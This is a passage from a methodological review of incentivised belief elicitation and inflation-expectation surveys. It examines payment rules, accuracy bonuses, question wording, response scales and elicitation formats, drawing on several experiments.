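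In the second test, participants knew the probabilities, so their beliefs played no role. The researchers offered 162 people a choice among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red and a blue ticket. The pairs had the same chances of winning as eleven possible answers under the binarized rule. Participants knew that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one decision and a 30% chance in another, but nobody told them which pair was best. At 20%, 50.6% chose a pair that matched a more central answer than the honest one and 19.8% chose a pair that matched a more extreme one, so at most three in ten chose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. At 30%, at most 43% did. A researcher who inferred beliefs from the other participants' choices would have got them wrong, whether those participants miscalculated or wanted insurance in case the less likely ticket counted.

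### Do other experiments find the same thing?

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data and confirms the pull towards the centre. This makes an error in the statistics less likely, but it can't show whether other people with other screens would behave the same way.

New experiments in Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* suggest that ordinary respondents might not understand the payment rules. Participants from Ohio State University's subject pool were given the binarized rule, the list version of BDM, or only a statement that honesty pays best. They answered some questions alone and others in pairs, agreeing on a number by chat. The chats gave the researchers evidence of what participants believed and whether they were trying to game the payments.

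Most people answered easy questions truthfully. When the chance of drawing red from a jar was 12 in 20, 96.6% of individuals under the binarized rule answered 60%, as did 91.7% with the list and 92.1% with only the statement. For a coin flip, the shares answering 50% were 84.8%, 91.5% and 93.7%. These questions are a weak test of the pull towards 50%, because their correct answers are already at or near it. In Pittsburgh the problem appeared when the correct answer was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%.

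Healy and Kagel also ran a looser replication of the Pittsburgh experiment on Prolific, with about 100 people in each of five versions, and concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface. Their participants typed a number, while the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, which makes it harder to enter an exact figure. Healy and Kagel also suspect that the Pittsburgh screen displayed the known chance too small and that the changing payment figures distracted people. The participants, illustrations and payment scales differed as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

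An imprecise slider can explain only part of the Pittsburgh result. When Danz and colleagues allowed for errors of up to five points, the rate of false reports on off-centre chances fell from 52.8% to 40.6%, which is still high. The group with the least information used the same slider but did not show the pull toward the centre. A more likely explanation is the combination of a slider and live payment figures, which encourages people to move the marker until they like the figures they see.

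In the Ohio chats, 16 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule experimented with the payment calculator, compared with 3 of the 61 pairs who used the list. Eight pairs under the binarized rule and three with the list at least once gave an answer that differed from a belief they had stated. One pair had settled on about 90 for a question about how many students knew the capital of Australia, then entered 100 because the calculator showed a higher chance of winning. Pairs experimented mostly on questions they didn't know how to answer.

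Presentation also affects BDM. Hao and Houser's *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (2012) compared a version in which people state a number with one that uses a rising clock. The clock version did better, according to Healy and Kagel's summary of the literature.

### Evidence from online workers

University students in a supervised session are well placed to follow complicated instructions. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tested the rules on 470 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in December 2019. They randomly assigned each worker to the binarized rule or BDM, both with a 40-cent prize, or to a flat fee of 20 cents per part of the task. All three groups reported the probabilities of five physical events, such as the roll of a die.

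| | Flat fee | BDM | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error (percentage points) | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Payment questions answered correctly at first try | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | 2.43 | 3.60 | 2.96 |
| Average time for the whole study (seconds) | 703 | 880 | 907 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but the extra three minutes are not. The comprehension scores are harder to compare because each payment method needed its own questions.

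Skill with numbers mattered far more than the payment rule. Burdea and Woon first asked workers six simple probability questions, and 18% got all of them wrong. Those who got three or fewer right were later 43 percentage points less likely to report a known probability exactly than otherwise similar workers with higher scores. The two complicated rules did seem to help workers without a college degree, but this was one of several subgroups in an exploratory study, so the result needs confirmation.

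The payment rule made more difference when workers judged how likely a statement was to be true, for instance that West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy. Compared with the flat fee, the binarized rule lowered the share of answers at exactly 50% by 8.5 percentage points and raised the share on the correct side of 50% by 8.8 points. Answers therefore moved away from the centre rather than towards it. Burdea and Woon had seen an early version of the Pittsburgh results, so they described the random draws but left out most of the numerical detail. They suggest that many people answer 50% when they mean "I haven't thought about it", and that a bonus gives them a reason to think.

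The same two researchers later reached a less favourable conclusion. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and BDM with introspection, asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than introspection. BDM also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both methods took more time and effort than introspection. Good probabilistic reasoning reduced errors under BDM but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who found BDM difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule.

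Burdea and Woon had recommended the binarized rule for unfamiliar questions. The newer finding weakens that advice, at least for known probabilities. Neither comparison showed that a complicated rule improved average accuracy.

### The case for simple rules

A payment formula can influence an answer only if the respondent has some idea how the answer affects the payment. Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Vlastimil Rasocha raise this problem in a 2021 review that ranks payment methods by complexity. They class BDM as "more complex" and the binarized rule as "very complex", although Burdea and Woon's workers found BDM harder. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) makes a similar argument about the Bayesian truth serum and more than twenty other methods for answers that nobody can check. He finds the evidence that they work sparse and weak, and mainly blames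 their complexity.

Danz and colleagues also favour simpler questions. A researcher can pay people for naming the most likely of several outcomes, or for a guess that falls within a set distance of the truth. Respondents can understand these rules at once, and they don't have to trade off one chance of winning against another. If a theory depends only on whether someone thinks an event is more than 30% likely, the researcher can ask just that. Simpler questions give less detailed information, but a precise report is of little use if people have distorted it.

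A payment rule can be easy to explain and still reward overconfidence. Drobot and colleagues' bonus for density forecasts did this, and so does a linear rule for a single event. Under the linear rule, the chance of winning equals the probability that the respondent gave to whatever happened. Healy shows in his lecture slides that the best answer is always 0 or 100%, unless the respondent's belief is exactly 50%. People who understand this rule better should therefore exaggerate more.

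In practice, few people gave false answers to improve their chance of winning. Healy and Kagel gave the linear rule to 60 participants without saying which answers paid best, and 89.8% of individuals still answered 60% to the question about the jar. One participant noticed that a false answer to another question raised the chance of winning from 52% to 60%, and persuaded a partner to give it. Healy and Kagel attribute the general honesty to an aversion to lying. This honesty limits the harm from bad rules but makes the benefit of good ones less certain, because people who ignore an incentive to lie may also ignore incentives to tell the truth. Relying on such indifference would also be risky with larger prizes or more practice. Danz and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which incentive-compatible rules outperformed others.

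For a point forecast, a prize for landing within a set distance of the actual value is a reasonable compromise. It doesn't always reward reporting the mean or median of the respondent's beliefs, but the researcher at least knows what it rewards and can explain the rule in one sentence.

### From known chances to real forecasts

Most of these experiments test whether people will repeat or calculate a probability. To forecast inflation, they must also form a belief, and a payment may encourage them to think harder as they do so. The Pittsburgh experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a bonus improves inflation forecasts. It does show that details of the payment can distort a number that a respondent already has, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't also distort an estimate that the respondent has to form.

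Danz and colleagues found signs of the same distortion in harder tasks, where participants saw balls drawn from the selected urn and then had to work out a new probability. When the correct answer was neither extreme nor close to 50%, 11.6% of those with the exact payment figures answered exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of those who knew only that honesty paid best.

The researchers also repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people judge how likely they are to rank first in a group of four, a real belief with no known correct value. Without payment figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who performed similarly did. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. The exact payment information hid a difference in confidence that the original experiment had also found.

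In a survey, a similar pull towards 50% would make people appear to overestimate unlikely events and underestimate likely ones. If respondents privately gave a recession a 20% chance but reported 29%, a researcher could easily mistake the extra nine points for pessimism. The pull would probably also spread out density forecasts, as it did the men's beliefs about their rank. An inflation rate has no natural equivalent of 50%, so the Pittsburgh results give no reason to expect point forecasts to be pulled towards any particular rate.

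The Ohio experiment is closer to point forecasting because it also asked for means and medians of known distributions. Pairs often got these wrong even though they could see all the probabilities. For a distribution with three slices, 45.7% of pairs under the binarized rule gave the wrong mean and 13.8% gave the wrong median. With the list, 28.2% gave the wrong mean and 25.4% the wrong median. In their chats, pairs seemed confused rather than manipulative. Even honest respondents may therefore report something other than the mean under a formula that rewards it, if they can't calculate one.

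Researchers also measure beliefs to predict behaviour. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared introspection with five incentivised methods in a simple two-player game. Introspection was just as accurate, but the incentivised beliefs better predicted what participants themselves did. That difference would matter to economists who study inflation expectations because those expectations affect spending, if it holds outside such games.

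### Telling respondents only that honesty pays best

Because the payment details can do harm, some researchers leave them out. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) describes an experiment that used the binarized rule without showing participants the exact formula. Healy and Kagel prefer a compromise for BDM. The instructions explain the list and say that truthful answers maximise expected earnings, but the decision screens contain no payment details. The description without figures used in Pittsburgh was a similar compromise, and its rate of false reports (24.5%) was not reliably different from the rate with no description.

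Telling respondents only that honesty pays best is adequate disclosure if it is true. Under the binarized rule, it is true for anyone who wants the highest overall chance of winning. It would be false for a cautious person offered a quadratic bonus in dollars, and for someone with skewed beliefs about inflation whose bonus halves with each point of error. A researcher who uses either of these bonuses can ask for an honest answer but shouldn't promise that it will earn the most.

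Even when the researcher's statement about the payment is true, respondents who never learn the formula can't be made honest by its mathematical properties. They are relying on the researcher's word, and would presumably give the same answers under any other hidden formula accompanied by the same statement. Danz and colleagues recognise this and call such a "black-box" arrangement jarring, although it gave them their most accurate data. Secrecy may not last in a repeated survey, since participants who saw what their answers had earned became less truthful within a few rounds.

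Respondents should at least have an optional link to the full rule before they answer, though most would probably ignore it. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people in the group with the least information could ask for the exact payment rule at the end, and one out of 60 did.

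## Does paying for accuracy change the forecasts?

In the inflation survey of September 2024, the average forecast was less than half as high when respondents could earn a bonus for its accuracy. Drobot and colleagues divided their 1,000 respondents into four groups of 250 with the same expected pay. Everyone gave a point forecast of inflation over the next year, read the latest inflation forecasts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, and then gave a density forecast. The groups differed in which of their two forecasts could earn them a bonus.

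| Forecast that could earn a bonus | Average point forecast | Standard deviation | Extreme point forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.52% | 24.9 | 35 |
| Density forecast | 6.75% | 22.6 | 31 |
| Either one, picked at random | 2.65% | 19.3 | 22 |
| Point forecast | 2.80% | 14.3 | 12 |

The last column shows how many of each group's forecasts were among the 100 farthest from zero. The first two groups had nothing to gain from an accurate point forecast, so their answers can be combined. Their 500 forecasts averaged 6.13%, with a standard deviation of 23.78 points. The 500 rewarded forecasts averaged 2.73%, with a standard deviation of 16.98 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the averages is about 0.8 to 6.0 points, so the bonus probably lowered the average, but by an uncertain amount.

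The typical forecast changed much less. The median was 2.7% without a bonus and 2.0% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages are further apart because a few people typed enormous numbers. If 34 of the 500 people without a bonus had each typed a number 50 points lower, the two averages would have been the same. Some of the enormous numbers were negative. Ignoring signs, forecasts averaged 15 points in the flat-fee group and about 7 points in the group that was certain of a bonus for its point forecast.

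Drobot and colleagues argue that the bonus did more than remove extreme answers. They compared the shares of rewarded and unrewarded forecasts at or below each possible value, and the largest gap was 14 percentage points. The gap stayed the same when they replaced every forecast outside the middle half with the nearest value in that half. The bonus therefore also changed some answers that weren't extreme, though this test doesn't show by how much.

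The comparison is less secure because the groups differed in gender. Women made up 64% of the people who could earn a bonus for their point forecast and 53% of the others. With 500 people in each group, random assignment would produce such a large gap in fewer than one survey in a thousand. Drobot and colleagues call it a coincidence, and note that women usually forecast higher inflation, so the imbalance should have worked against their result. After adjusting for gender, age, income and other characteristics, they also found that rewarded forecasts were less extreme. But the imbalance may mean that the assignment wasn't fully random or that different kinds of people dropped out of each group, in which case the groups could also differ in unmeasured ways.

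### Comparing the forecasts with actual inflation

The official inflation figure came out after Drobot and colleagues had revised their paper. Consumer prices rose 2.8% in the year to September 2025 on the index used for the bonuses (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Personal Income and Outlays, September 2025*, 2025). The paper ties the bonus to the inflation "reported" in September 2025, which could also mean the August rate. That rate was 2.7%, according to the agency's historical comparisons in *September 2025 Personal Income and Outlays* (2025), so the choice makes little difference.

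By this measure, the average rewarded forecast, 2.73%, was almost exactly right, while the average unrewarded forecast was 3.3 points too high. But the unrewarded forecasts had the more accurate median, which was nearly right at 2.7%, while the rewarded median of 2.0% was 0.8 points too low. Under the halving rule, a forecast of 2.7% would earn $9.33 and one of 2.0% would earn $5.74.

Half of the unrewarded forecasts were at or below 2.7%, so most of these respondents did not overestimate inflation. The average was too high because the high forecasts were so far off. A central bank would have seen a large upward bias in this group if it tracked the average, but none if it tracked the median.

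The lower answers looked better when compared with professional forecasts. The professionals expected 2.11%. The rewarded median was within about 0.1 points of that, and the unrewarded median was 0.6 points above it. But the professionals' forecast turned out to be 0.7 points too low, although a single year's miss may be bad luck.

Drobot and colleagues also estimated what each person would have earned if inflation had matched the Federal Reserve's forecast for 2025. Compared with the flat-fee group, estimated earnings were 24–34% higher for people with a randomly chosen bonus and 33–49% higher for people certain of a bonus for their point forecast. This is a better test of individual accuracy than comparing averages or medians, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. The test should be repeated with the actual inflation figure, under which somewhat higher forecasts would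 earn more.

### Did people take more care?

Respondents rounded less when accuracy could earn them money. The share who gave a whole number fell from 91.4% without a bonus to 77.2% with one, and the share who gave a multiple of five fell from 42% to 25%. Drobot and colleagues interpret this as greater effort. But someone who knows that official inflation figures have a decimal place may type 2.9 instead of 3 without thinking any harder about inflation. Such small changes could also account for part of the 14-point gap in the middle of the distribution.

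The flat-fee group took nine and a half minutes on average to complete the survey. People with a bonus for the point forecast took about a minute longer, and those whose bonus could depend on either forecast took nearly two minutes longer. Some of the extra time must have gone to reading about the bonus, but probably not all of it. People with a bonus for only the density forecast also had a payment rule to read, and they took just 20 seconds longer than the flat-fee group, a difference that could be due to chance.

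The most persuasive evidence of greater care comes from a question that carried no bonus. On the same page as the point forecast, respondents estimated inflation over the previous twelve months, when the latest official rate was 2.5%. People without a bonus for their point forecast missed that rate by 17.3 percentage points on average, and those with one missed it by 9.5. The halving rule did not apply to this question, so it could not have changed which answer was best. The bonus most likely made people read the page more carefully or take the numbers on it more seriously.

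Unrewarded forecasts for a longer period show a similar pattern. In March 2025 the team surveyed 514 new people. Half received a flat fee, and half were offered a bonus for either an accurate point forecast or an accurate density forecast of inflation over the next year. Neither group could earn anything for forecasting inflation three years ahead, yet that forecast averaged 6.95% in the flat-fee group and 4.24% in the bonus group. This difference is less certain (p = 0.07), and it may partly reflect people's wish to give similar answers to similar questions.

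People may also have looked up the answer. In the March survey, 8% of the flat-fee group and 15% of the bonus group said they had consulted a source. Drobot and colleagues consider this increase too small to explain the changes in the September forecasts. That is reasonable for the distribution as a whole but less convincing for the average, because a few extreme answers can account for most of the difference. If the extra people who searched would otherwise have given answers like 50%, searching could have lowered the average a lot.

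Drobot and colleagues also think the bonus made people rely less on past inflation. In the flat-fee group, people who thought past inflation had been one point higher gave forecasts that were 0.33 points higher on average. The figure was 0.10 when the point forecast was certain to earn a bonus and 0.30 when the bonus depended on a random draw. The team then used the correlations between perceived and expected inflation to set up an economic model in which inflation lasts longer if people base their expectations on past inflation. Their warning, based on this model, that central banks may overestimate how long inflation lasts therefore depends on a change that is clear in only one of the two rewarded groups.

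A bonus announced during a survey can affect only how well respondents use what they know and whether they look something up, because it comes too late to change how closely they followed inflation in the previous year. If a bonus removes an error, the error probably came from inattention to the survey. An error that remains despite the bonus is more likely to reflect what respondents actually think.

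### Learning from an official forecast

Researchers often give respondents information to see how much it changes their expectations. In this survey, the learning rate is the share of the gap between a person's first forecast and the Federal Reserve's that their second forecast closes. Someone who first says 6%, reads an official forecast of 2% and then says 3% has a learning rate of 75%. Drobot and colleagues report that rewarding accuracy in the second forecast tripled the learning rate.

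The tripling is hard to see in the unadjusted learning rates, which were 94% with a flat fee and 100% with a bonus for the density forecast. The team compared both with the flat-fee group in the March survey. That group was not shown the official forecast but still moved 91% of the way to it, so the differences are 3 and 9 percentage points.

This strange result comes from switching between two types of answer. A respondent could type 50% as a point forecast, but the highest range in the density forecast was "12% or more", which the team counted as 12%. Someone who typed 50% and then put all the probability in the highest range would appear to have moved 80% of the way to an official forecast of 2.7%. Subtracting the 91% leaves about 3 percentage points of learning with a flat fee and 9 with the bonus, three times as much.

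The ratio is very uncertain because its denominator is small. The denominator is estimated at 2.8 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so its true value could easily be 1 or 5. The bonus would have multiplied learning by nine in the first case and by less than two in the second. The comparison also assumes that people in March 2025 would have switched between the two types of answer in the same way as people in September 2024.

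The payment rule could also explain this, because it favoured putting all the probability on the most likely range. Many respondents, having just read an official forecast, would have chosen the range that contained it. If everyone did this, their second forecasts would be identical regardless of their first, and the measured learning rate would be exactly 100%, which is what Drobot and colleagues found in the group with this bonus. The official forecast may have persuaded some of these respondents, but an uncertain person following the payment rule would have given the same answer.

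Once people had read the official forecast and answered in ranges, the bonus made little difference to the average. The second forecasts averaged 2.6% with a flat fee and 2.8% with a bonus for the density forecast.

### The gender gap and spending plans

Women report higher inflation expectations than men in many household surveys. Drobot and colleagues say that accuracy incentives entirely resolve this puzzle, because the gap is statistically significant only in the groups without a bonus for their point forecast. The table shows how many percentage points higher women's point forecasts were than men's, before and after adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics.

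| Forecast that could earn a bonus | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Density forecast | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Either one, picked at random | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Point forecast | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Women's forecasts were higher in every group. The smaller gaps are not statistically significant, but this does not show that they are zero or that the bonus reduced the gap. Showing a reduction requires a test of the difference between the gaps, which Drobot and colleagues do not report.

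Their estimates and standard errors allow an approximate test of whether the bonus for the point forecast narrowed the gender gap. After adjustment, the gap averages 6.2 points in the two groups without the bonus and 3.3 points in the two groups with it. The difference of 2.9 points has a standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be due to chance. Before adjustment, the gap falls from 7.1 to 1.9 points, and a change that large would occur only about 3.5% of the time if the bonus had no effect. The bonus may therefore have narrowed the gap, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether the estimates are adjusted. Drobot's *Incentives in Macroeconomics* (2024), the plan that the team registered before the survey, also doesn't include the gender gap among its main or secondary outcomes.

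The evidence on spending has the same weakness. People who expect prices to rise faster should, other things being equal, plan to spend more over the next year. In the March survey, each additional point of expected inflation was associated with 0.22 points more planned spending growth in the bonus group and 0.11 points more in the flat-fee group. Drobot and colleagues conclude that rewarded forecasts predict spending better. But the bonus group's estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the difference between the groups is smaller than its standard error of about 0.14. The survey also had about half the 1,000 respondents specified in the registered plan.

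There is stronger evidence that respondents gave more consistent answers when offered a bonus. In March, a person's point forecast differed from the average implied by their density forecast by 9.8 points without a bonus and 3.6 points with one. Some of this improvement follows automatically from fewer extreme point forecasts, which the density forecast could not represent.

### Two studies with smaller effects

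A bonus for matching experts had a much smaller effect in an experiment by Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2021), reported in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*. In early 2019, they asked Americans how inflation and unemployment would respond to events such as a rise in interest rates or oil prices. They offered some respondents an extra $0.50 if one randomly chosen answer came within 0.2 points of the average expert's.

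Offering to pay for accuracy raised the share of inflation predictions that went in the direction supported by economic research from 44.7% to 49.1%. The share for unemployment stayed at 50.8%. Across all predictions, the offer had no detectable effect, even though respondents who received it spent 39 seconds longer on the questions, an increase of almost a quarter.

The effect may have been smaller in Andre and colleagues' study partly because careless answers could not be as extreme. They told everyone the current inflation rate and collected the forecasts with a slider that started at that rate and only went from −2% to 8%. Drobot and colleagues let people type any number, so there were many more extreme answers for a bonus to prevent.

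More effort also doesn't help much if respondents and experts have different ideas of how the economy works. In the full household survey, 57% predicted that higher interest rates would raise inflation, while about two-thirds of the experts predicted that they would lower it. When Andre and colleagues asked another sample what had come to mind, households were more likely than experts to think of firms passing on higher borrowing costs to customers. A respondent who holds this view can think longer and still give the same answer. The prize for matching experts only helps if the respondent knows or can guess what experts would say.

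*How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (Roth and Wohlfart, 2019) found that paying for accuracy had no detectable effect on recession forecasts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the probability that the US economy would shrink in the last quarter of 2018. Their median answer was 45%, compared with 10% among professional forecasters. Some workers could earn up to $1 under the quadratic scoring rule, but their answers were distributed similarly to those of the other workers (p = 0.319). The lack of a financial incentive therefore doesn't fully explain the workers' pessimism.

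The bonus may still have affected some people. Some may have thought harder and lowered their forecasts, while others may have moved towards 50% because the quadratic rule makes that a safer answer. These changes could have cancelled out. A probability must also lie between 0 and 100%, which leaves less room for the extreme answers that raised the average inflation forecast.

### Effort, sincerity and a different best answer

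A bonus can make people work harder on a forecast or give them a reason to report what they really think. It can also change which answer is best for them, even if their beliefs and effort stay the same. All three effects can move the average forecast in the same direction, but only the first two can be expected to improve the data.

There is strong evidence that payment increases effort, both in inflation surveys and elsewhere. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) compared real and hypothetical payments in *Real incentives really matter*. People worked slightly harder for hypothetical payments than when money wasn't mentioned, but real payments had a much larger effect, even when the hypothetical amounts were enormous. Professional forecasters also respond to rewards. In *Incentive-Driven Inattention*, Gaglianone, Giacomini and colleagues (2022) found that a forecasting contest affected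 both how often forecasters updated their inflation forecasts and how much they changed them. Their model implies that forecasts would be most accurate if the contest coincided with the release of new data, when paying attention takes the least effort.

Greater effort doesn't necessarily remove a bias. In a 2023 paper, Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Students were paid either nothing for correct answers, a standard laboratory payment, or a hundred times that payment, which was more than a month's income. The tasks covered four well-known sources of error: ignoring how common something is when judging its probability, letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, failing to reason through hypothetical cases, and accepting an obvious but wrong answer to a puzzle.

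With the highest payments, students took 40% longer to respond but performed only slightly better or no better. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition. A few dollars in an online survey are therefore unlikely to correct a forecast bias that comes from not knowing how to solve the problem. They are more likely to help when people could give a better answer but don't bother, which is probably true of many who typed extreme inflation forecasts.

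The best evidence that payment makes answers more sincere comes from questions about politics. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Both fell. In 2015, John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues published two experiments that tested whether people believed such answers or were just supporting their party. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also offered a smaller payment for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

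The second payment, for answering "don't know", shows that many people had little confidence in their partisan answers. If a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 25 cents, people who care only about their average payment should give an answer only if they think it has more than a 25% chance of being right. Many of those who had given answers favoring their party when unpaid chose "don't know" when they could earn money for it.

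Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found a similar effect in the same year, using nationally representative samples and questions about economic conditions. Payments reduced the differences between the parties, and so did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. The appeal is useful evidence because it gave people no financial reason to report anything other than their belief, though it may have made them more careful as well as more sincere.

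Partisan forecasts are harder to interpret than partisan answers about the past, because a person who dislikes the president may sincerely expect a recession. In the summer of 2017, when the president was a Republican, Roth and Wohlfart found that Democrats were much more pessimistic about the economy than independents, and Republicans much more optimistic. They later tested the bonus by comparing all rewarded forecasts with all unrewarded ones, so they could easily have missed a change in the gap between the parties. Drobot and colleagues recorded political affiliation but used it only to adjust their estimates. Neither study therefore shows whether money makes economic forecasts less partisan.

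The formulas prove that some bonuses change the best answer, but it is much less clear how many people notice and respond. In the inflation survey, the most suggestive sign that some did is the learning rate of exactly 100%. The median point forecast also fell from 2.7% to 2.0%, as it would under the halving rule if people thought very high inflation was possible but unlikely, though chance could explain the fall.

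Researchers could measure this effect by offering two groups bonuses of similar size under different formulas. If both groups put in similar effort, a difference between their forecasts would come mainly from the formulas. A third group could receive a flat fee and an appeal like the one Prior, Sood and Khanna used. If the appeal worked as well as a bonus, researchers could avoid rewarding the wrong answer and would not have to wait a year to pay people.

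## How do the wording and the answer format shift the number?

A bonus can change a respondent's forecast without changing their view of the economy. So can the wording of the question, the ranges on the screen, the tool for entering the answer and any numbers the respondent has just seen. The main experiments on these features other than bonuses paid flat fees, so they show how far answers move when respondents earn nothing extra for accuracy.

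### "Prices" or "inflation"

In *The Effect of Question Wording on Reported Expectations and Perceptions of Inflation*, Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw and colleagues compared questions about "the rate of inflation" with questions about "prices in general" and "prices you pay". Forecasts were lower and varied less when the question mentioned inflation. The other two wordings made people think more about their own shopping, and their answers tracked the large price rises they expected for food and transport but not the small ones they expected for housing.

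When a survey asks about "prices you pay", people can reasonably answer with the rising cost of their groceries. Their answers look biased only if the researcher compares them with an official index that gives housing a large weight. An average answer above the official rate is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge inflation when the question uses this wording.

Some wording changes seem harmless. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, cite a 2020 study that found no systematic difference between asking about the "overall inflation rate" and asking about "prices overall in the economy". Perhaps the words "in the economy" are enough to draw people's attention away from the prices they pay themselves.

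### The ranges on the screen

Becker and colleagues ran their own experiment on density forecasts, for which the researcher has to choose the ranges. They recruited 1,301 Americans on Prolific in December 2021, when inflation was about 7%, and paid each £1. About 100 people saw the New York Fed's standard scale, which has ten ranges centred on zero. The others each saw one of twelve altered scales. The table shows some of the results, with uncertainty measured as the standard deviation of a person's density forecast.

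| Scale | Limits of the closed ranges | Average mean forecast | Average uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved down by 12 points | −24% to 0% | −0.5% | 3.4 |
| Standard | −12% to 12% | 5.9% | 3.8 |
| Moved up by 12 points | 0% to 24% | 8.3% | 4.1 |
| Half as wide | −6% to 6% | 4.8% | 2.2 |
| Twice as wide | −24% to 24% | 6.8% | 7.6 |

Shifting the scale up or down shifted the forecasts in the same direction, and doubling its width doubled the apparent uncertainty. People filled in about six ranges on average, however wide the ranges were. Someone who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three ranges on the standard scale but only one on a scale four times as wide. If this person fills in six ranges anyway, the wider scale makes them look far less certain.

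Respondents also assign more probability to a range when it is split into smaller ones. On the standard scale, they gave a 13% chance to inflation between −2% and 2%. When Becker and colleagues divided the centre of the scale into more ranges, this rose to 20%, although the average of respondents' mean forecasts hardly changed. The standard scale has narrower ranges near zero than further out, so it probably exaggerates how many people expect low inflation.

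The Bundesbank repeated two of these changes in its own household survey in June 2022, with 4,094 usable responses. Moving the scale up by 4 points raised the average mean forecast from 6.7% to 7.3%, compared with a rise from 5.9% to 6.8% in the US. Adding ranges near the centre raised the probability that respondents assigned to outcomes between −2% and 2% from 5.7% to 8.8%. The German households did not come from Prolific, so the effect of the scale isn't limited to people who answer surveys for money.

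Respondents may be drawn to the middle of whatever scale they see, or they may reasonably assume that researchers who know about inflation would put the plausible values there. The US survey helps to separate these explanations because everyone went on to give a point forecast. People who had learned something from the scale should have used it in that forecast too, but the forecasts did not differ reliably between the shifted scales and the standard one. This favours the first explanation, though groups of 100 are too small to rule out a modest effect on the point forecasts.

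The scale also distorts changes over time. Moving it up by 12 points raised the average mean forecast by about a fifth of that. If people's reports always fell a fifth of the way from their belief to the centre of the scale, then on a scale centred on zero, a rise in expected inflation from 2% to 7% would look like a rise from 1.6% to 5.6%. A central bank would underestimate the change even if it kept the same scale for years.

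Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, found that the same US households gave different probability distributions for inflation when they answered with fixed ranges than when they answered questions about scenarios. The difference was smaller for unemployment.

### Turning ranges into a mean

Respondents to a density question don't state a mean, so researchers have to calculate one. The simplest method is to multiply the midpoint of each range by the probability assigned to that range, then add up the results. An open-ended range such as "12% or more" has no midpoint, so researchers must first choose an endpoint for it.

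Suppose a respondent gives the probabilities in the table below. One researcher follows Becker and colleagues and assumes that the top range is twice as wide as its neighbour, so it ends at 20%. Another assumes that it ends at 40%.

| Range | Probability | Midpoint if the top range ends at 20% | Midpoint if it ends at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| 4% to 8% | 40% | 6% | 6% |
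| 8% to 12% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 12% or more | 20% | 16% | 26% |
| **Mean** | | **8.2%** | **10.2%** |

The same answer produces means two points apart, and the standard deviation rises from 4.5 to 8.2 points. The median is 7% either way because it lies in a closed range.

The assumed width of the top range hardly matters when people put little probability there, which is usual when inflation is low. From 2017 to 2019, respondents to the New York Fed's survey put less than 7% there on average. In March 2022 they put more than a fifth there, as the respondent in the example does. At that level, each extra 10 points of assumed width adds at least a point to the average mean forecast, so a researcher could create or remove a sizeable bias just by changing the width.

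Becker and colleagues' most striking result, an average of −0.5% on the scale they had moved down by 12 points, also depends on how the top range is counted. That range was "0% or more", and they treated it as 0% to 8%, with a midpoint of 4%. A respondent who was sure of 7% inflation would therefore be counted as expecting 4%. Respondents put 64% of their probability in this range, so counting it as 7%, close to actual inflation, would raise the average from −0.5% to about 1.4%. Becker and colleagues warn about this scale and also report a comparison that doesn't depend on the midpoint. Respondents put a 36% chance on deflation with this scale, 9% with the standard one and 3% with the scale moved up by 12 points. The scale does change people's answers, but part of the shift in the mean comes from counting the top range as 4%.

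### Typing, sliding and choosing

Researchers can avoid fixed ranges by letting respondents supply their own limits. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, tested this against known distributions. About 3,600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched 100 simulated election results, each for about half a second, and then used one of five formats to describe how likely different results were. The results came from one of four distributions, either symmetric or lopsided, with a small or large spread.

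The team measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The table shows the sum of the divergences for the four distributions.

| Format | What the respondent provides | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Own range | Most likely, lowest and highest values, and probabilities for the two bounds | 0.28 |
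| Quartiles | The median and the two quartiles, with a chance to correct them | 0.65 |
| Balls in bins | 100 balls placed in fixed ranges | 0.91 |
| Wide cut-offs | Most likely value, and the chances of a result below 40% and above 60% | 1.31 |
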